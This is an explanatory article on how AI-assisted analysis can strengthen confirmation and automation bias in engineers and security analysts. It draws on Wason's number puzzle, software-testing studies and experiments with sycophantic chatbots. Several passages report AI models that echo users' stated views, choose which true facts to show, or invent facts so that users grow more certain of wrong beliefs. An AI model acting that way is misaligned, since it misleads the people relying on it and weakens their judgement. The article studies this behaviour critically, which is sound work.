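# How AI-assisted analysis can amplify confirmation bias in engineers and security reviewers, and what countermeasures have been proposed

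## What are confirmation bias and automation bias in technical review?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied confirmation bias since 1960, mostly with laboratory puzzles, and much of the early work on automation bias concerns airline cockpits. Both are now relevant to software engineers and security staff, who increasingly start from what a language model has written about the code or incident they are examining.

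In code review, a colleague checks a programmer's change to shared software before it is added. The programmer submits the change with a short description of its purpose. The colleague reads the added and deleted lines, comments on them, and approves the change or sends it back. The description usually appears first on the screen, so the reviewer can form an opinion of the change before reading the code.

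A static analyser is a program that checks code for defects without running it. For example, it might trace text from a web form to the point where the code inserts it into a database command, and warn that an attacker could exploit this. Some warnings are false, so a person has to read each one and decide whether to fix the code or dismiss the warning.

Alert triage is the work of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to signs of attack. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a known attack or departs from what is normal for an account or machine. Analysts know that most alerts are harmless. For each one, an analyst checks the context (earlier logins, the device, what the account did next) and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it on for investigation.

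### Confirmation bias and its classic test

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies). Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, adds that the selectivity is unwitting. A person with confirmation bias believes that the inquiry is fair, unlike a defence lawyer who deliberately gathers only the helpful facts. The person doesn't need a stake in the answer, because people favour even hypotheses that they picked up a minute ago and don't care about.

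Biased search means looking only where support is likely to be. Biased interpretation is subtler, and involves misjudging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. That strength depends on the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an analyst thinks that an odd login is just an employee on holiday, and notes that whoever logged in typed the right password. A thief with a stolen password would have done the same, so the ratio is close to 1 and the password does little to distinguish the two explanations. Nickerson cites several experiments in which people attended to the first probability and ignored the second. Memory can also be biased. Nickerson describes work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults misremembered either the evidence or their theory, so that the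 two seemed to agree better than they really had.

The classic measurement of confirmation bias tests how people search for evidence. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and learned each time whether the set fitted. Wason asked students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The session continued after a wrong announcement and ended when the student found the rule, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

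The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who guessed "numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18 got a yes both times, and would have gotten one for any other set that went up by two. Only a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could show that it was wrong.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Wason also calculated each student's ratio of sets that contradicted their stated ideas to sets that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. On average, the six tried eight sets before announcing a rule, and the others tried fewer than four.

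After Wason rejected a student's rule, the next set the student tried still fitted that rule in more than half the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in new words. One of them first said that "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is equivalent. That student gave up after 45 minutes. Still, 21 of the 29 students eventually found the correct rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study that gives language models the same puzzle.

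### When testing for a yes is sensible

Wason's paper does not use the phrase "confirmation bias", and whether the students showed one is debatable. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes their habit more neutrally as a positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis by examining cases they expect to fit it. Such a test can still prove the hypothesis wrong. Suppose the guess is "going up by two" and the true rule is "consecutive even numbers". The set 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves the guess. Testing sets that don't go up by two would never disprove it, because those sets aren't consecutive even numbers either and would get the no that the guess predicts.

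So the strategy misleads completely only when the true rule is broader than the hypothesis and contains it, which is how Wason built the puzzle. Outside the laboratory people rarely know which situation they are in. Klayman and Ha showed that the better bet depends on how common the thing is. Write p for the share of cases that truly have the property, and assume that the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case predicted to have the property lacks it, and z⁻ the chance that a case predicted to lack the property has it. Then

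z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

and whenever p is below one half, positive tests turn up errors more often. Take 10,000 alerts with 100 real attacks among them, and a rule of thumb for spotting attacks that also picks out 100 alerts, 60 of them rightly. Checking the alerts that the rule picks out exposes a mistake 40 times in 100. The 40 attacks that it missed lie among the other 9,900 alerts, where a check exposes a mistake about 4 times in 1,000.

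That does not settle what a security team should do, because the two mistakes have different consequences. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, whose main worry is hiring someone incompetent, with a doctor facing a dangerous infectious disease, who should re-examine people who tested negative in case one of them has it. Triage is closer to the doctor's case, because a false alarm wastes an hour, while a company may lose its data if an intrusion is missed. That is a reason to re-check closed alerts, even though nearly all of those checks will find nothing.

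Klayman and Ha also distinguished two meanings of "looking for disconfirmation" that people often confuse. The first is testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will fail, and the second is testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Philosophers of science have recommended the second. The two coincide in Wason's puzzle, but elsewhere they can call for opposite tests.

### Confirming tests in software, before AI assistants

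Programmers test software by choosing inputs and checking the outputs, so the number puzzle applies fairly directly to their work. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments on people of varying expertise and found substantial evidence that they used a positive test strategy, favouring inputs that would show the program working. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, had testers think aloud and traced much of this pattern to the specification, the document that sets out what the program should do. Testers based their ideas about what to test on the specification and tended not to consider tests beyond it.

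The most careful measurements come from four experiments in *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers counted a test as confirming when it checked only what the specification stated. If the specification states that a telephone field accepts digits, entering digits is a confirming test, but entering the plus sign of an international number is not. In the first experiment, 43 master's students in Oulu, Finland, designed tests for a music-playing application. Their lecturers had expressly taught them to think beyond the specification, but every student whose tests the researchers could use covered a larger share of the possible confirming tests than of the possible non-confirming ones.

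Half of the Oulu students had 30 minutes and half had 60, and the shorter time made no detectable difference to the bias. When Salman and colleagues pooled this experiment with three later replications, they found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. The pooled result deserves more weight than the first null result, since a modest effect could easily go undetected in one class of 43. But results also varied between sites for reasons the team could not identify, so the effect may not be the same size everywhere.

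How much harm this habit does depends on the specification. If the specification covers every case, including every invalid input, tests that follow it will too, but real specifications leave a good deal out. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in released software and reports that the bias sometimes leads programmers to blame the wrong cause when they debug. None of these experiments involved security analysts, and designing a test is a different job from judging someone else's change. The finding about specifications seems most relevant to AI-assisted work, because an AI-written summary of a change also reaches the reviewer first and suggests what to look at.

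### Automation bias

An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates this with a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when no alarm sounds and a pilot on autopilot fails to notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude.

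Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, they have seen the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The two forms probably call for different remedies. A prompt to open the log might help someone who neglected to look, but it would do little for someone who looked and still deferred to the machine.

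Researchers explain the bias in two ways that roughly match this division. People may accept the machine's answer to avoid searching for themselves, or they may trust the machine more than its record justifies. The evidence for each explanation depends on the task. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early experiments, where contradicting information was easy to get, a belief that computers are superior strongly predicted obedience to wrong advice. Where the information took work to find, such beliefs mattered much less than vigilance and effort. Technical review usually requires such work, since confirming that a warning is false may mean reading several files. Romeo and Conti note earlier findings that undue trust grows as checking gets harder.

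Under the definition, a person shows automation bias only if evidence against the machine's answer was available. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction may be biased if the instruments plainly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues would also excuse someone whose workload made checking unreasonable, an exception that could cover many analysts on a busy shift.

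### One login alert, several possible biases

Several related terms describe other ways people and AI can go wrong together. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or number one sees, whether it came from a person or an AI. Sycophancy is a fault of the model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) defines it as a tendency to give answers that match what the user appears to believe, often sacrificing truth to do so. Overreliance is the broad term for accepting wrong AI output or delegating to an AI when one should not, whatever the cause.

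Suppose a security analyst gets an alert for a 3 a.m. login to an employee's account from a country new to that account. The analyst recalls that the employee had a conference abroad and suspects that the alert is harmless. In fact, a thief has the password. A few minutes after the login, the account began forwarding all its mail to an outside address, and the analyst can see this in the mailbox log with one click. The analyst asks an AI assistant about the alert, the assistant labels it harmless, and the analyst closes it.

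| Bias | What the behaviour would look like | What would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The analyst looks up the conference dates, takes the correct password as reassurance and looks no further | The analyst accepts "harmless" at once but picks holes in "suspicious" |
| Weak automation bias | The analyst reads the label and closes the alert without opening the mailbox log | Analysts with no opinion beforehand also skip the log once they have a label |
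| Strong automation bias | The analyst sees the mail forwarding and still defers to the label | Analysts who see the same log without a label pass the alert on |
| Anchoring | The assistant gives a risk score of 10 out of 100, and after seeing the mail forwarding the analyst moves only to 25 | A first score of 10 from a colleague holds the analyst's estimate down as much |
| Sycophancy | The analyst types "this is just travel, isn't it?" and the model agrees | A neutral question about the same alert gets a different answer |

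An analyst who closes the alert because of the wrong label makes an error of commission. If the AI had instead screened the alerts and left this one out of the queue, and the analyst had never looked for it, the error would be one of omission.

The organisation's records may show only that an analyst closed a real intrusion after an AI had labelled it harmless. Any row of the table can lead to this outcome, and more than one can apply at once. For example, an analyst may ask a leading question, get a sycophantic answer, and then not open the log because of that answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a study of pathologists, uses the term false confirmation for the general pattern in which a person's judgement and the AI's output are both wrong, so the error stands. The term describes the outcome but does not establish whether the analyst would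 have caught the intrusion without the AI.

Even a record of what the analyst looked at can mislead. Soon after Wason's paper was published, the psychologist Norman Wetherick objected that a single test does not show what the tester intended, a point Nickerson takes up. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to support "going up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". Similarly, an analyst who checks the conference dates may want reassurance or may be testing the travel theory fairly, since the theory would fail if the employee had no trip booked.

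To tell the two biases apart, a researcher needs the analyst's judgement from before the AI answered, a log of the evidence the analyst opened afterwards, and AI answers that sometimes agree with that judgement and sometimes contradict it. Under automation bias, people should lean towards the AI's answer in both cases. Under confirmation bias, they should show the pattern Romeo and Conti describe, relying too much on a system that reinforces their view and too little on one that might correct it. The wording of the question must also stay the same throughout, because if it reveals the analyst's suspicion, the model may repeat that suspicion as a finding.

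## How can an agreeable AI strengthen a wrong belief?

An AI that tends to agree can make people surer of a mistake even if everything it tells them is true. Batista and Griffiths treat this as a sampling problem. A person states a guess, the AI returns examples that fit the guess, and the person counts them as independent evidence, even though a different guess would have produced different examples. Nearly all the experiments on this effect used members of the public, not engineers or security staff, so applying the results to technical review takes some inference.

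In the number puzzle, someone guesses "even numbers going up by two", and the AI offers 8, 10, 12 as another example that fits the rule. The even numbers from 2 to 100 make 125,000 possible sets of three, counting different orders and repeats, and only 48 of them go up by two. If the AI draws its examples at random from whatever the true rule allows, 8, 10, 12 is about 2,600 times more likely under the guess than under the looser rule "any even numbers". A person who assumes a random draw is therefore right to become much more confident in the guess. But if the AI chose the set because it matched the guess, the same set would have appeared under either rule, so it doesn't help the person choose between them.

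Even a perfectly rational user with no confirmation bias ends up misled after making one wrong assumption about how the AI chooses what to show.

### The argument in symbols

Let d₀ be what a person has seen so far, and p(h | d₀) the person's belief in an explanation h. The person tells the AI one explanation, h\*. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state explanations in proportion to belief, so that someone who is 70% sure of an explanation states it 70% of the time. The AI then supplies new evidence, d₁, and the person updates by Bayes' rule:

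p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

After seeing d₁, the person's belief in h is proportional to their earlier belief in h times the probability of seeing d₁ if h is true. An impartial AI ignores h\* and draws d₁ from the real world. As such evidence accumulates, the person comes to believe the explanation that best predicts it, which is the true one if they have thought of it.

An agreeable AI draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), the evidence one would expect if the stated explanation were true. To get the average belief afterwards, Batista and Griffiths sum over every explanation a person might state and every piece of evidence the AI might return:

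average p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h\* of p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) ]

The denominator and the last bracket are the same sum, so they cancel. Summing the remaining p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) over all possible evidence gives p(h | d₀), so the average belief is unchanged.

Suppose 100 analysts look at the same event and each is 70% sure it is harmless. Seventy tell an agreeable assistant that it looks harmless, 30 say it looks malicious, and each asks for one more piece of evidence. Harmless events produce reassuring evidence 90% of the time and malicious events 20% of the time. The assistant gives reassuring evidence at the rate that fits each analyst's stated view, so 63 of the 70 and 6 of the 30 receive it, and their belief that the event is harmless rises to 91%. The other 31 get worrying evidence, and their belief falls to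 23%. The average across all 100 is still exactly 70%.

These figures are the same whether or not the event is an attack. If it is an attack, an impartial assistant drawing on the real evidence would have raised only 20 analysts to 91% and lowered the other 80 to 23%, bringing the average down to 36%. With the agreeable assistant, after many more rounds, about 70 analysts would be almost certain that the event is harmless and about 30 almost certain that it is malicious. The group would be no closer to the truth, even though each analyst had grown more certain.

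### How much should agreement count?

The same arithmetic gives the value of a simple verdict. An analyst is 70% sure that an event is harmless and says so to a tool. The tool labels 90% of harmless events "harmless", and mislabels 20% of malicious events the same way. If it agrees with the analyst, the analyst's belief should become

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 91%

If the tool always echoes the analyst, it returns "harmless" whatever the event is, so the analyst's belief should stay at 70%. If it echoes the analyst half the time and judges the event properly the other half, it returns "harmless" with probability 0.95 for a harmless event and 0.60 for a malicious one, and the belief should rise to about 79%.

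The analyst sees the same verdict in all three cases. An analyst who mistakes the pure echo for a real judgement will move to 91% without any evidence, and to 98% after asking again and counting the second answer as new evidence. But the tool that echoes half the time can contradict the analyst only when it is making a real judgement, so a verdict of "malicious" should lower the belief to 23%, just as it would from a tool that never echoes. Someone who suspects sycophancy should therefore discount agreement but give disagreement full weight.

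Real AI tools can partly echo their users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without any special instructions. On one benchmark, it matched the user's stated view on 72% of questions, where 50% would be neutral. On another, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the model ended with the correct answer only 60% of the time. This rose to 82% when the model was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

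Real users don't know the echo rate and have to infer it from the chatbot's answers. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated perfectly rational users in this position. In each of up to 100 rounds, the user gave an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replied with one fact. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

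This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered the user and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning the simulated users also helped a good deal, but they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the answers. A chatbot limited to true facts misled more warned users than one that made facts up, probably because selected facts are harder to spot than invented ones.

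With both remedies in place, the remaining increase was sometimes small, and the simulation's settings were arbitrary, so the rates are weak evidence about real conversations. But the result about true facts matters for technical work, because a security assistant that quotes only genuine log lines can still mislead an analyst by leaving others out.

### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's puzzle in which the AI chose the examples. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave another set that fitted the rule, and the person guessed and rated again. The chatbot gave one more set before the final guess and rating. The researchers randomly assigned each participant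 to a chatbot with one of five kinds of instruction.

| Instruction to the chatbot | What it showed someone who guessed "up by two" | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use random even numbers from a fixed list | Sets unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradict the guess | A set such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | Whatever the model chose | 11.8% |
| Confirm the guess | A set such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
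| Run the game, with no advice on choosing numbers | Whatever the model chose | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction, rising by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the uninstructed one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and 56.8 with random sets. Most people in the random group still hadn't found the rule, so their loss of confidence was justified. Among all participants who never found it, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points and the contradicting one lowered it by 15.8.

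The most direct test of the theory compared confirming sets with contradicting ones. Discovery rates differed by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). One possible reason is that a contradicting set is also chosen with the guess in mind. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "up by two" but suggests "equal steps", which is also wrong. Random sets are less likely to lead people from one narrow guess to another. The difference between random sets and the uninstructed chatbot was much larger, at 23.6 points, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their predictions.

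Dropout differed between the groups, with final confidence ratings missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group. People baffled by the random numbers may have been the most likely to leave. Dropout can't explain the whole gap in discovery rates, though. Even if a sixth of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

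Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the uninstructed chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because their test treated discovery rates as equivalent even if they differed by up to 11.9 points, twice the uninstructed group's rate. The experiment also does not establish why the uninstructed model's examples were so unhelpful. The model may have been agreeing with the participant, or it may have interpreted a request for help as a request to verify the guess.

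The participants were lay people who spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and they couldn't test sets of their own. An analyst can open a log or ask a colleague, and a programmer can run the code, so both can get evidence that the AI doesn't control.

### Leading questions

Even an AI with no tendency to flatter will return one-sided evidence if the question is one-sided. An analyst who asks "why might this login be harmless?" will get a list of innocent reasons from an assistant that is correctly following the request. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied such questions in 21 experiments with 9,906 people.

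In one study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated what they currently believed, and wrote a search query to learn more. Those who thought the item was healthy tended to ask about its benefits, and those who thought it unhealthy about its risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had meant to confirm their belief, and leaving them out hardly changed the result, so people slant their questions without noticing, even when they want to find out the answer.

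Slanted answers then affect what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", so the two groups started with similar beliefs on average. Afterwards, their beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of their assigned query, even though the answers also acknowledged the other side. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but Google searches produced the same pattern.

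In a small experiment with 130 people, those who ran a second search stayed as close to their original belief as those who ran only one. The researchers had more promising results when they made a chatbot cover several perspectives whatever the question. Its users came away with different beliefs from people who got narrow answers, and they found it just as useful.

Chat may also encourage slanted questions more than a search box does. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), about 15% of the queries people put to conversational search tools leaned towards their existing attitude, compared with 1.5% on ordinary web search. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study of people learning about a topic in their own time, 33% of entries from ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow query, compared with 4% from Google users. The diary counts are only a rough guide, and a narrow question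 isn't necessarily biased. Still, people give a chatbot more context than a search box, and that context often includes what they already think. If they are wrong, the answer itself can be less accurate. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), planting a wrong hypothesis before an AI agent searched cut accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points.

### Certainty, and a liking for agreement

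Political conversations are closer to ordinary chatbot use than a number puzzle is. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the participant's view on subjects such as gun control and abortion, and told others to challenge it. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

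*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validating chatbots made people about 4 percentage points more certain and their attitudes 2.7 points more extreme. These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation on subjects where people already have firm opinions. GPT-4o with no instruction to validate did not significantly increase extremity.

The third experiment tested the effects of praise and evidence separately. Some chatbots backed up their agreement or disagreement with facts, and others just agreed or disagreed. Only the chatbots that gave facts moved people's attitudes apart. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but did little to change opinions. This fits the sampling account well, since that account says the selected evidence shifts the belief. It also suggests that making an assistant sound less flattering would not help much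 if it still selected facts the same way.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found larger effects when people discussed personal conflicts. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. Two experiments with imagined quarrels produced effects in the same direction. In one of these, whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an AI made no difference to its effect on their judgement.

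The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The 25% is therefore the difference between the effects of endorsement and disapproval, and some of it may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. It is also much harder to check whether someone is right in a quarrel than whether a line of code has a bug.

In both sets of experiments, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again, and many described it as objective or fair. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw validating chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. These judgments are nearly the opposite of what the arithmetic implies, which is that disagreement from a sycophantic tool deserves the most weight.

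Newer results suggest that users don't want more agreement than they already get. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no better than the uninstructed one. The version instructed to be accurate scored 3.7 out of 5 for trust, against 4.3 for the uninstructed model, and it also scored lower on respect and satisfaction. People seem to dislike contradiction, or perhaps the tone in which the model delivered it, but the study could not separate the two.

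The four versions did not differ significantly in their average effect on people's confidence. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the uninstructed one, but this difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

### When an agreeable AI still helps

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, including forecasting the stock market, dividing money and updating probabilities. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some of them then talked to an AI before everyone made a final choice.

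The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leaning on average, and the gap between those who started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Confidence also rose, so higher confidence after talking to an AI is not in itself a sign of harm. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the AI to push people further apart.

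When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but the people using it still ended up no further apart than those who chose alone. The people using this version also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

These findings are compatible with Batista and Griffiths's theory. Their derivation assumes an AI that draws all its evidence from the user's hypothesis, and the chatbots in the number puzzle could offer only more examples. In the decision tasks, the AI could also supply information the person lacked, such as how to work out a probability, and even its slanted answers contained some of it. That AI resembled the tool that echoes the user half the time, whose agreement is still worth 9 points.

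The value of the assistant's answer to an analyst depends largely on what evidence the assistant has. If it can read the mailbox log, its answer may include the suspicious mail forwarding even while it politely agrees that the employee is probably travelling. If it has only the analyst's description of the alert, its agreement adds little beyond general knowledge about such alerts, and the analyst should keep their estimate close to 70%.

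## Do experts accept AI advice more readily when it matches their own view?

Physicians, psychologists and pathologists seem to accept AI advice more readily when it matches their own view. This is not clearly a bias, because agreement between two informed judges is a good reason to be more certain. None of the studies tested security staff or software engineers, so the findings apply to technical review only by analogy, since reviewers who use AI also judge uncertain cases alongside it.

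A sycophantic AI adjusts its answer to match the user's stated opinion. But an AI with no information about that opinion will also match it sometimes, and in some of those cases both the user and the AI will be wrong.

### Conflict and false confirmation

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) sorts cases by whether the person and the AI are each right, adapting a 2021 scheme by Jussupow and colleagues. In a true conflict, only the AI is right, and the person risks rejecting a correction. In a false conflict, only the person is right, and they risk giving up a correct answer. In a false confirmation, both are wrong and agree, as when the analyst and the assistant both took the thief's login for a harmless one.

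False confirmation is the hardest of these errors to notice. If the analyst and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the analyst has a reason to look again. A false confirmation looks exactly like a case where both are right, so to catch it the analyst would have to doubt both judgements without any prompt. The organisation probably won't catch it either, because few people reopen an alert that both an analyst and an AI marked as harmless.

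More detailed questions offer some protection, because a reviewer and an AI that are both wrong may still give different answers. For example, the reviewer may attribute a crash to the login check while the AI attributes it to a database query. Rosenbacke concedes that the scheme does not allow the answer "maybe", which is often the honest one in medicine.

Medical ethicists disagree about whether a physician needs another opinion when an AI agrees with them. Kempt and Nagel proposed that a physician who uses AI for a second opinion should consult another human only if the AI's answer differs substantially. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, consider Kempt and Nagel's rule hazardous, but think it impractical to get a second human opinion every time. Whether or not the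 AI agrees, they would let the physician decide when to seek one, based on the uncertainty, the stakes and the patient's wishes. They also estimate, from assumed error rates rather than real cases, that false confirmation affects between 5% and 30% of joint decisions.

### Why agreement is real evidence

Suppose an analyst judges 1,000 alerts and gets 800 right, while an AI gets 900 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 740 alerts, both being right on 720 and both wrong on 20. About 97% of their shared answers are therefore right. On the 260 alerts where they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. Given those odds, it is sensible for an analyst to accept matching advice at once and hesitate over conflicting advice.

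Shared answers are less likely to be right if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the analyst, perhaps because its developers trained it on analysts' past decisions. In the extreme case, the analyst is wrong on all 100 alerts that the AI gets wrong, and on another 100. They now agree on 900 alerts, but only 89% of their shared answers are right. False confirmations have risen from 20 to 100, although neither the analyst nor the AI has become less accurate.

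Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate one that made other kinds of errors. This may partly be because people who make the same mistakes as an AI will agree with it more often. Still, the result suggests that the AI that people agree with most may be the least useful for catching their mistakes.

To demonstrate bias, a study therefore has to show that people give agreement more weight than it deserves. This is harder than counting how often people accept advice, because researchers need to know how often the person and the AI are each right on their own, and how often both are wrong on the same case. They also need to know how confident people are in answers they share with the AI, including the wrong ones, and whether people stop checking sooner than the odds justify. An analyst who is 97%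 sure of every shared answer is well calibrated in the first example above and overconfident in the second.

### Physicians predicting ear infections

Most of these figures come from an experiment by Rosenbacke. Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals read the records of ten young children and predicted which would have repeated ear infections. The records listed seven risk factors, such as family history and number of siblings. Each physician gave a first answer for every child, then saw the AI's prediction and could change the answer. Rosenbacke told them to assume that the algorithm met national guidelines, but it was right for only six of the ten children.

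| Situation before the physician saw the AI's prediction | Answers | Answers changed | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| True conflict (only the AI right) | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| False conflict (only the physician right) | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| False confirmation (both wrong) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 110 | 15 | 52 |

No physician changed an answer that the AI agreed with. When the AI disagreed, they changed 29% of their answers if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, so they showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. Rosenbacke attributes about two thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but by the counts at this stage it accounts for 24 of 52 errors, or 46%.

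Keeping every shared answer was the best available choice, even though it may look like confirmation bias. Shared answers were right 35 times out of 59, so switching them all would have corrected 24 errors and created 35 new ones. The physicians couldn't look for more evidence because they had only the seven risk factors.

Confidence well above 59% in the shared answers would have suggested bias, but Rosenbacke did not measure confidence in each judgement. There is a hint of bias in the interviews, where one physician said, "I don't change where I'm already correct", apparently taking the AI's agreement as proof of being right. Rosenbacke acknowledges that proving a bias would require a different experiment.

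The study was also small. All 11 physicians judged the same ten children, and the AI was wrong about only four of them, so the 110 answers include reactions to just four AI mistakes. The task was difficult too. The physicians' first answers were right only half the time, whereas predicting repeated infections for every child would have been right for seven out of ten.

In the bachelor's thesis *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke (2026) found the same pattern of revisions in a larger dataset of 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed and often did when it disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. Even the most accurate quarter of the dermatologists did not reliably catch cases where the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis.

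Making people more suspicious of agreement may not help much. Rikard Rosenbacke, who ran the ear-infection study, also reanalysed a German experiment in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The clinicians rated their trust in the AI for each case after seeing its explanation. When they rated it below 4 out of 10, they changed half of the wrong answers on which they and the AI had agreed, but also 40% of the right ones. To distinguish their mistakes from their correct diagnoses more reliably, they would have needed more evidence about the patient.

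### Psychologists and triage advice

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants read cases and received recommendations from a mock AI. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgement.

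The acceptance result is weak evidence of bias. If a recommendation matches someone's diagnosis, rejecting it means rejecting their own answer, so people would accept matching advice more often even if the AI had no influence on them. The trust result is stronger evidence, but someone with good grounds for a diagnosis has some reason to trust a source more when it reaches the same diagnosis.

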